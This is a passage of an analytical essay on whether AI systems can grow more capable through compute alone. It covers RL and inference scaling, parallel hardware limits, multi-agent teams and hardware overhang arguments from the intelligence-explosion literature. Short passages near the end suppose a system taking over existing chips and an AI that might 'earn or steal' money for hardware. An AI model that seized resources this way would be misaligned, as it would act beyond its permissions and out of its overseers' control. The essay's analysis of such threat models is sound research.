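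AI companies still benefited from RL because they started with so little of it. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total cost of training rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 chips, this increase would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original one. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL before it became too expensive.

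### How far reinforcement learning can go with a fixed recipe

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs, but advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt" because it rests on a few data points from one company, taken from graphs with no numbers on the compute axis. A later version of the o1 graphs, which Ord reproduces, has relative numbers and confirms the hundredfold range. The evidence is still a few data points from one company, though, and nobody outside the leading companies can easily check whether the pattern holds for their newer models.

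Epoch AI also points out that RL lets a model do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, so Ord's exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute can't measure this gain.

Epoch AI's third objection is that better methods can greatly improve how RL scales. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing RL methods, and their best recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as steeply with compute as a widely used alternative. This is a good reason to doubt that Ord's slope applies to later models. But ScaleRL is new software, so it doesn't help a system whose software stays the same.

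For such a system, the same experiments are less encouraging. Khatri and colleagues found that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

(*R* − *R*₀) / (*A* − *R*) = (*C* / *C*_mid)^*B*

Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. The left side is the gain so far divided by the remaining gain, and it grows as a power of compute. If *R*₀ is 0 and *A* is 1, this ratio is the odds of success.

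But *A* was only 0.61 for ScaleRL on maths problems that Khatri and colleagues had set aside for testing, and more compute never takes the model past that ceiling. If *B* = 1, a system that has made half the possible gain needs nine times the compute to reach 90% of that gain and 99 times to reach 99%. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, such as calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other changes only helped the model approach its ceiling faster.

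Researchers infer the ceiling from a fitted curve rather than from seeing a model stop improving. Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, but this only doubled the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears at far more compute than most RL runs use. Before then, a plain logarithmic curve also fits well. Extrapolations with either curve were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few studies of the subject exist.

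A system can also raise the ceiling by spending compute on a larger model, which had a higher ceiling under the same recipe in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found, in one controlled domain, that a model's loss after pre-training strongly predicts how well it performs after RL. More compute can therefore keep improving the results of RL, but part of the improvement depends on pre-training, which has poor scaling exponents.

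### A hundred tries at the same problem

Repeated attempts at a problem require no training. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% chance per try, ten tries give 9.6%, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. The chance of a solution grows almost in proportion to compute at first, as in the proportional system, and flattens only when a solution is nearly certain.

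This works only if there is a way to identify the right answer. A system that makes 100 tries and picks one at random still has a 1% chance of being right. It could instead choose the most common answer, which helps if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 101 tries then picks the right answer about 98% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote picks it about 2% of the time, so the extra compute makes the system less accurate.

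An unreliable checker also limits how much extra tries help. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. If each try has a 1% chance of being right, about half of the submitted answers are wrong, however many tries the system makes. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, more than 90% of the submitted answers are wrong.

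Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee the figures of 63% and 95%, because problems differ in difficulty. The table shows the share of problems solved in three imaginary collections.

| Tries per problem | Every problem has a 1% chance per try | One problem in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | Equal numbers with chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
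| 10 | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 75% |

The first two collections have the same average success rate on a single try, so an ordinary test score would be the same for both. In the third, each tenfold increase in tries solves another 20% of the problems. The returns are logarithmic because each increase brings the next, harder group of problems within reach, not because any single problem has logarithmic returns.

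### Open problems from Paul Erdős

Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, is a nearly perfect checker for mathematics. Epoch AI used it to test models on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

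Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with much larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all these attempts cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Eleven times the spending thus produced two and a half times as many solutions. The three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each, compared with $10,000 each for the first two. But these figures don't give a scaling exponent, because the extra attempts had different budgets and agent set-ups, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. One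 of the three additional solutions also came from the benchmark run, where a pricing error let attempts exceed the $300 limit. The model disproved conjecture No. 1 for $405, which was too expensive to count.

The results show how much the conjectures vary in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 completed attempts on these 61 conjectures, or 7%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about 13 conjectures instead of five. The 14 successful attempts cost a total of less than $4,600, so about 98% of the money went on failures.

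The other 56 may not be hopeless, though. If each attempt on them had a 1% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would happen 18% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Without knowing what those proofs cost, we can't tell how much of the progress came from larger budgets and how much from a better model.

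### Larger budgets for a single attempt

When a model makes independent attempts, it can't build on earlier ones. It can instead use a larger budget for one long attempt, in which it uses tools, tests its work and revises its answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much this helps. Its main experiment covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table gives average gains over the usual token budgets, and its last column is calculated from those gains.

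| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
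| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increased only a little. But on HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain, since they come from only 12 problems and vary widely between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when a checker told them whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they got no such feedback. Even the lower figure comes from lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

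Longer reasoning can lower accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which it did, by Gema and colleagues and by Laban and colleagues, and they limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the length at which published accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks. Beyond such a peak, the scaling curve slopes downwards, so a system with fixed software gains nothing from extra compute unless it stops reasoning early or uses the compute in some other way.

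Cyber-security tasks are among the most favourable cases, because the agent can usually test whether an attack has worked. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as in the third imaginary collection above. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to 14. The exponent is about 0.65, so doubling the horizon takes nearly three times the tokens. The comparison of model families gave an exponent of 0.45 for training compute, but it used different tasks and a 50% success rate.

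AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger inference budget than older ones. So better training improves how inference scales, much as Ord argued for RL. A system that only gives the same model a larger budget does not get this improvement.

### Paying again for every answer

A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent and a better one takes 30 times as many tokens, a billion of the better answers cost $300 million instead of $10 million. If the developer could get the same improvement by spending $100 million on training, the training would add only ten cents to the cost of each answer over a billion answers, or one cent over ten billion.

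For the compute loop, this difference matters more than the exponents. Suppose that a firm has *C* units of compute, uses *r* units for each answer, and can charge a price *p*(*r*) that rises with the quality of the answer. Its income is then

*C* · *p*(*r*) / *r*

The most profitable amount of reasoning, *r*, maximizes *p*(*r*)/*r* and doesn't depend on *C*. When the firm buys more chips, it should therefore use them to sell more answers of the same quality. It then grows like the reinvesting firm whose capability never changes. A better-trained model, by contrast, raises the value of the work on every chip, which made growth faster than exponential in the earlier equations.

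The conclusion changes if the firm runs out of customers at the current quality, since it can then use its spare chips to improve each answer. It also changes if the firm can reuse an answer, because even a very expensive answer can then repay its cost. A proof needs to be found only once, and one good chip design can go into millions of chips.

Ord thinks cheap RL scaling is nearly over, so he expects most further gains to come from using ever more reasoning tokens at inference. In another essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he warns that the cost of each use now has to grow exponentially to keep progress on trend.

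Epoch AI replies that a given level of capability soon becomes cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less, to about a third. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

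*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) contains evidence for both sides. It compares what models cost to run on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI says, but the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

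Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress depended on higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. Adjusting for cost made much less difference in competition mathematics and software engineering. The GPQA Diamond estimate is fragile, because the adjustment made no difference among the seven record-setting models alone.

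For a system that can't change its software, Ord's view is closer to the truth. The falling prices in Epoch AI's trend come partly from cheaper chips, but also from smaller models that match older large ones, shorter reasoning and more efficient ways of running a model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold reduction in price per year to better algorithms, and they use a hardware trend in which prices fall 30% a year. From cheaper hardware alone, the price of the $50,000 task would still be $24,500 after two years and would take about 13 years to reach $500.

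### Training on expensive answers

A developer can spend extra compute once to get a gain that would otherwise require extra compute for every answer. To do this, the developer lets a model reason at length or try many times, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains a new model to produce them directly. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

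Suppose each try costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, so a solution costs $100 on average. If a model trained on the successful tries succeeds half the time, a solution costs $2. A training run that costs $1 million pays for itself after about 10,000 solutions. The new model can also make 100 tries of its own, which may solve problems the old model couldn't, and the developer can train on those solutions too. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that models using extra inference might produce training data for their successors this way, which could lead to very rapid progress.

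If the procedure stays the same from round to round, this still counts as compute alone. It would also restore the feedback that longer reasoning alone lacks, because each round would improve the work done on every chip. It is much less clear whether the rounds would keep producing gains. RL already trains a model on its own successful attempts, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments the fitted gains approached a ceiling when the model, recipe and problems stayed the same. To keep improving, the system would probably need larger models and a supply of new problems whose solutions can be checked reliably.

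Distilling a model into a smaller one also loses some ability. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that below some size a model probably can't have strong general abilities however it is trained. The small chess network that imitated a larger one similarly fell short.

The method also depends on the first model solving some problems. Epoch AI got 14 verified proofs of five results from GPT-6 Astra's work on the Erdős conjectures, and a later model could learn from them. The 172 attempts on the other 56 conjectures used far more compute and produced no complete proof to learn from.

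## Many chips and many copies instead of one smarter system

Scaling exponents are based on the total number of operations, which treats ten thousand chips as equivalent to one chip ten thousand times as fast. But buying more compute mostly means buying more chips, and extra chips get more done only if the work can be divided among them. If it can't, a system's returns on hardware are even worse than its scaling curve suggests. However, chips that can't make a system smarter can still run more copies of it, and a thousand copies might achieve things that one can't.

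### One job on many processors

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours. Five of those hours are steps that must happen one after another, and the other 95 can be split evenly among any number of processors. With 100 processors, the divisible part takes 0.95 hours and the whole job 5.95, so the job finishes 16.8 times as fast. With 1,000 processors, it takes 5.095 hours and finishes 19.6 times as fast. The job takes at least five hours with any number of processors, so the speed-up never exceeds 20. A single processor 1,000 times as fast would finish the job in six minutes.

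This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If a share *s* of the work is serial and *n* processors divide the rest,

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

In 1988, John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines usually tackle bigger problems. Suppose the job grows until it takes a machine with 1,000 processors 100 hours, and five of those hours are still serial. In the other 95 hours, the processors do 95,000 hours' worth of work. One processor would need 95,005 hours for the whole job, so the speed-up is about 950.

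| Processors | Speed-up of a fixed job | Speed-up of a job that grows with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 |

A long chain of reasoning, in which each thought depends on the last, resembles the fixed job. Training a larger model on more text is closer to the growing job, but the part that must be done in sequence grows too.

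### Dividing a training run

Developers train a language model in steps. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of text and calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the model predicts that text better. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so the steps must happen in order, and the chips can split only the work within a step.

The simplest way to split training across chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, then the chips combine their adjustments. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each chip has to receive about two numbers per parameter in every step, however many chips take part. If the batch stays the same, doubling the number of chips halves the calculation on each but hardly changes the data it receives. If the calculation takes 0.8 seconds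 and the exchange takes 0.1, the exchange adds no time because the chips can do both at once. With eight times as many chips, the calculation also takes 0.1 seconds, and adding more chips no longer shortens the step.

Developers can also split each layer of the network among several chips or put different layers on different chips. These methods require the chips to exchange data in other ways, and large training runs usually combine them.

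Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured how efficiently Nvidia's H100 chips train a model together in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. They trained a model with seven billion parameters and kept the amount of text per chip at each step constant, so the batch grew with the number of chips. When they increased the number of chips from 128 to 2,048, each chip's output fell by 37% because the chips spent more time waiting for data. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did only about ten times as much work, while each chip's power use fell by just 6%.

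Results were worse when the batch size stayed the same as chips were added. With 32 examples per step, 16 chips used 40% of their theoretical capacity for useful calculation, but 256 chips used less than 15%. Sixteen times as many chips therefore did less than six times as much work.

Much of the 37% loss came from the way the software divided the work. At 2,048 chips, also splitting layers among chips raised throughput by 53%, which would make up for nearly all of the loss if the two tests are directly comparable. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, a 2026 report on the Apertus model, also found much smaller losses, with efficiency of about 80% on 4,096 chips in tests that started at 32. If 32 chips are the baseline, 128 times as many chips did about 100 times the work.

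But this took coordinated changes to several layers of software and to the network settings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta developed new communication software for clusters of more than 100,000 chips because traditional methods were too slow at that size. A system whose software can't change would get such gains only if its developers had prepared it for a much larger machine. Otherwise, its losses could be severe. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that with pure data parallelism, efficiency fell by 10–30% each time the number of chips doubled, and in some cases it was below 50% at just 64 chips.

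Faster chips don't fully avoid the problem either. The H100 calculates more than three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but moves data only about 50% faster. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the same training on both, the H100 used 41% of its theoretical capacity, compared with 60% for the A100, so it trained only a little over twice as fast. A better network can recover some of the loss. In simulations of training GPT-3 on up to 8,000 chips, *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that faster connections between machines made scaling up to 4.2 times as efficient.

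### How much text fits into one step

A larger batch gives each chip more to do between exchanges and can reduce the number of training steps. Each step adjusts the model using an estimate from one batch. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, because a few pages are a poor sample of all text. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate enough to halve the number of steps. Once the estimate is precise, adding more text to the batch barely helps. The critical batch size is the point where the returns from larger batches start to fall.

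Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from a 2018 study by Sam McCandlish and colleagues:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + *b*_noise/*b*)

where *b* is the batch size and *b*_noise measures how noisy the estimates are. A batch of size *b*_noise achieves half of the maximum progress, and one ten times as large achieves 91%. The second batch takes ten times the calculation but makes only 1.8 times the progress. Another tenfold increase would add 9%.

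The critical batch size grows during training and is larger for better models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain this by arguing from information theory that the closer a model's predictions are to perfect, the more text it takes to detect the remaining errors. They infer that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. Since that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/6, the batch can grow as compute to the power 1/6. Training text grows as the square root of compute, so the number of steps grows as compute to the power 1/3. A run with a thousand times the compute therefore has ten times as many steps, and each step must take a tenth as long for the run to finish in the same time.

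Other estimates are more favourable. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the batch could grow as compute to the power 0.33, although they trained many of their models on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of training text, and it cites an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.47. If text grows as the square root of compute, the exponent for compute is about 0.24, roughly halfway between the other two. The earlier fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about runs thousands of times larger.

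Better methods can also reduce the number of steps. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training let a billion-parameter model reach a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

### The largest possible training run

Even with unlimited chips, a training step has a minimum duration. A signal takes about a microsecond to travel between machines, and a chip takes several microseconds to complete even a tiny calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a delay of nine microseconds per matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network. A model with 100 layers does two of these per layer to make its predictions and two more to calculate the adjustments. These 400 multiplications happen one after another, so a step takes at least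 3.6 milliseconds.

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At four million tokens per step, the model trains on about 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, enough for 4.4 × 10^14 parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training then takes 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. This is the largest run that could finish in three months, regardless of the number of chips.

Efficiency starts to fall long before that, because data doesn't reach the chips fast enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for three-month runs on H100s. Beyond that point, output per chip is roughly proportional to the number of chips raised to the power −1/4 or −1/3. On Chinchilla's curve, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, which in this range would require roughly 400 to 850 times as many chips.

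Both limits are theoretical and very sensitive to the assumptions. With DeepSeek's estimate of how the batch can grow, efficient training continues up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude further. The model also ignores chip failures, so it is somewhat optimistic. In the simplified equations, the largest possible run grows as the square of the training time, so a year allows sixteen times as much compute as three months. But in the compute loop, longer training also delays the next round of purchases.

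Money would probably run out before adding more chips stopped helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that a training run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. A well-prepared system should therefore be able to keep growing its training runs over the next few orders of magnitude of compute, though parallel hardware would make them somewhat less efficient.

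### More copies or faster thinking

Running copies of a finished model avoids most of these problems, because copies that work on separate tasks don't need to exchange anything. The chips used for a single training run can also run many copies. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much work as making the predictions. The run of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example used 5.8 trillion tokens, so at the same efficiency, the same chips could produce about 17 trillion tokens in another three months. That is about 45,000 copies working around the clock, if each writes 50 tokens a second.

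If the number of chips then grows a hundredfold, the owner can run a hundred times as many copies, 4.5 million, even if the model never improves. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered whether this could amount to an intelligence explosion. Like Chalmers, he argued that a speed explosion, which he defined as a rapid increase in computational resources, isn't necessarily one.

He imagined a society of virtual people on computers that keep getting more powerful. If the extra compute speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for them, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the people, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from a given amount of information. If the extra compute is used to add more people, each of them stays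 as intelligent as before, but the larger society may produce more inventions per year.

In the paper where he discussed brain size, Yudkowsky was more impressed by speed. He imagined minds that run a million times as fast as human ones and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He argued that it would be strange to expect such minds to take the usual year and a half or so to produce the next generation of computer hardware. This is a good argument against treating the historical pace of chip design as fixed. It is less persuasive about the factories and experiments that chip design depends on, which don't speed up just because the designers do.

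A million copies running at ordinary speed do as much thinking in a year as one mind running a million times as fast, but they can't replace it. If the copies exchange results once a month, they can build on each other's work only 12 times a year. The fast mind can do a million years of thinking in which each idea depends on the last.

Buying more chips of the same kind adds copies much more readily than speed. A language model produces its tokens one after another, and a model with 100 layers has to do 200 matrix multiplications for each token. If the nine-microsecond delay applies to each multiplication, one chain of thought can't exceed about 550 tokens a second, 11 times the speed of the copies above, however many chips work on it. Special chips or better software might raise this limit, but more of the same chips would not. A speed explosion like Chalmers's therefore depends on faster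 chips, while a system that can only buy existing ones will mostly gain more copies.

### What a larger group can do

Hutter accepted that a growing society might count as an intelligence explosion if we treat it as a single organism. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but he found it far from obvious that intelligence keeps rising as groups grow without limit. He also saw no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

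His point about decisions is plausible, but decisions are particularly bad tasks to divide, because a committee of a hundred still makes only one decision. Research and commerce divide more easily. Kremer's finding that larger human populations grew faster is some evidence for collective ability, since population changed much more than human brains did over recent millennia. But those people specialised, lived in different places and had centuries to pass on what they learned, whereas copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

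Growth economists use a duplication exponent, λ (lambda), to describe how research speeds up with the number of researchers:

pace of research = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number makes research 1.41 times as fast, and multiplying it by a hundred makes research ten times as fast. With λ = 0, adding researchers doesn't speed up research at all.

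The exponent is usually below 1 because people duplicate one another's work. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will investigate 9.6 different ideas on average, and 20 will investigate 18.2, so doubling the group nearly doubles its progress. But 100 researchers will investigate 63 ideas and 200 will investigate 87, an increase of only 37%. λ therefore falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 as the group grows. Copies of a single model may do worse than random, because their identical training leads them to the same ideas. They could do better if one copy assigned each of the others a different idea, but the ideas would run out at about 100 copies.

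For a poorly scaling system, running more copies may still be a better use of compute than training a larger model. Suppose its owner has a hundred times as many chips and λ is 0.5. Running a hundred times as many copies of the old model makes research ten times as fast. If the owner instead trained a new model with a hundred times the compute, Hoffmann's rule implies it would have ten times as many parameters. Each copy would then need about ten times the compute to run, so the chips could run only ten times as many copies as before. The extra copies alone would make research 3.2 times as fast, so the larger model is worth training only if its quality makes research at least another 3.2 times as fast.

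On Ord's measure, a hundredfold increase in training compute raises accuracy by 26%, which seems too little. In the comparison of the Llama and Qwen families, the same increase made the time horizon about eight times as long, which might well be enough. Whether the gain is enough depends on whether the research consists of many small tasks that the old model can already do or long ones that it can't.

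### Replacing one strong worker with many weak ones

If a task has 50 steps that all have to be right, a strong worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 61% of the time. A weak worker who gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only 0.5% of the time.

If a program can check every step, two weak workers together match the strong one. When both try a step independently, at least one gets it right 99% of the time, and the program picks the correct result. If the program can check only the finished task, about 180 weak workers must each attempt the whole task to reach the same 61% success rate.

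Running many copies of a weak system is much more useful when a task divides into parts that each copy can do and that somebody can check separately. It also helps if the copies fail independently, because a second copy that fails at exactly the same steps as the first contributes nothing.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of a single AI agent with that of four kinds of team. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action with a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a final step combines their results. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. Agents in decentralised teams discuss the task with one another, and hybrid teams have both a coordinator and some discussion. The experiment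 covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and each team's members shared the same total number of reasoning rounds that a single agent got.

| Tasks | Success of a single agent | Success of the best type of team | Relative change, best type | Relative change, worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
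| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and types of team, the average effect was −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. In a centralised team, one agent can follow regulation and news, a second can read company filings and a third can assess the effects on operations. A single agent works through the same sources one at a time and doesn't get very far with any of them.

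The Minecraft tasks are sequential. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone on the crafting grid and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and discussing them used up rounds that the team needed for the task.

In financial analysis, teams of weaker agents could outperform a stronger agent working alone. Google's models scored 28% alone and 74% in centralised teams, while OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone. These figures are somewhat doubtful, because the team scores for the three companies average 72%, not the 63% reported for all models together. But the larger benefit for weaker agents is consistent with another result, that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks.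 The office tasks are an exception to this tendency, but it suggests that copies help most where a single system is still weak and the work can be divided.

Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of compute among several agents. Their results are too pessimistic for the compute loop, because some of the losses came from agents that had too few rounds left to think, and a system that buys more chips could give each new agent a full budget. On the Minecraft tasks, though, the additional agents would have nothing useful to do even with a full budget.

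Coordination also uses compute. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Their teams had at most four agents, so we can't use their experiment to estimate λ for thousands of copies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams on developing web applications. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. The result concerns token use rather than success, but if it holds for other work, a system with enough chips for 1,000 agents would do better to run 125 teams of eight on separate projects than to put all 1,000 on one.

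## Where the additional compute would come from

A system needs chips to run more copies or train a larger model. It can take over existing chips, which may give it a quick jump in compute, but this ends once it has them all. Manufacturers can also make more chips, which can continue for decades, though each round takes months or years. A lasting compute loop therefore needs new production.

### Buying existing hardware

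The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known case for a quick expansion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described progress with the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for hardware, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more. Over a longer period, growth would depend on better chips and on how fast manufacturers responded to rising demand.

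A quick expansion is easiest if there is a hardware overhang, as there was for chess in the mid-1990s. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) explains that the first powerful AI system could then quickly be followed by many more.

One participant in the reading group doubted that AI developers would leave such a stock of hardware unused. If hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, a project should have bought plenty of it long before its AI reached human level. Another participant replied that a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for more chips, but admitted that this would matter more for a very small team than for a government-funded project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

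The doubt is especially justified for systems that scale poorly. Suppose 100 million suitable chips exist and a program reaches half of human capability on 100 of them.

| Scaling exponent | Chips needed for human-level capability | Human-level systems that all the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 102,400 | 977 |
| 0.05 | 105 million | 0 |

With an exponent of 0.1, the overhang is about 500 times smaller than with proportional returns, and it also adds less capability. If the owner combined all 100 million chips into one system, its capability would only double. With an exponent of 0.05, the program can't reach human level until manufacturers make more chips.

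### Early and late arrival

Shulman and Sandberg argued that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether hardware or software is ready first. If the software is easy to write, human-level AI arrives early, on a machine close to the limit of what its developers can afford. The developers then have little spare hardware to run more copies, so hardware growth at first limits the speed of the explosion.

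If the software is hard to write, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. After the price halves ten times, a budget that once bought hardware for one system buys enough for 1,024, and a sudden explosion becomes possible. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

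A poorly scaling system could be an exception, because it might need so much hardware that it arrives late and still leaves little to spare. Sandberg didn't account for this because he assumed that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware.

However, a system that needs many chips for training may not need as many to run. In the earlier example, the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP could afterwards run about 45,000 copies of the model, and the chips for a run a hundred times as large could run about 450,000 copies of the larger model. A developer that needs a lot of compute for training because returns are poor may therefore be able to run a large AI workforce as soon as training ends. This doesn't help if the model also needs very long reasoning or many attempts to work at a human level, because each copy then uses far more compute.

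### Benthall's argument from rising costs

Once a system has taken over the available hardware, further growth depends on the cost of getting more. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used this to argue against Bostrom's explosion. He assumed that optimization power rises in a straight line with the system's intelligence *I*, so that

d*I*/d*t* = (*αI* + *β*) / *R*

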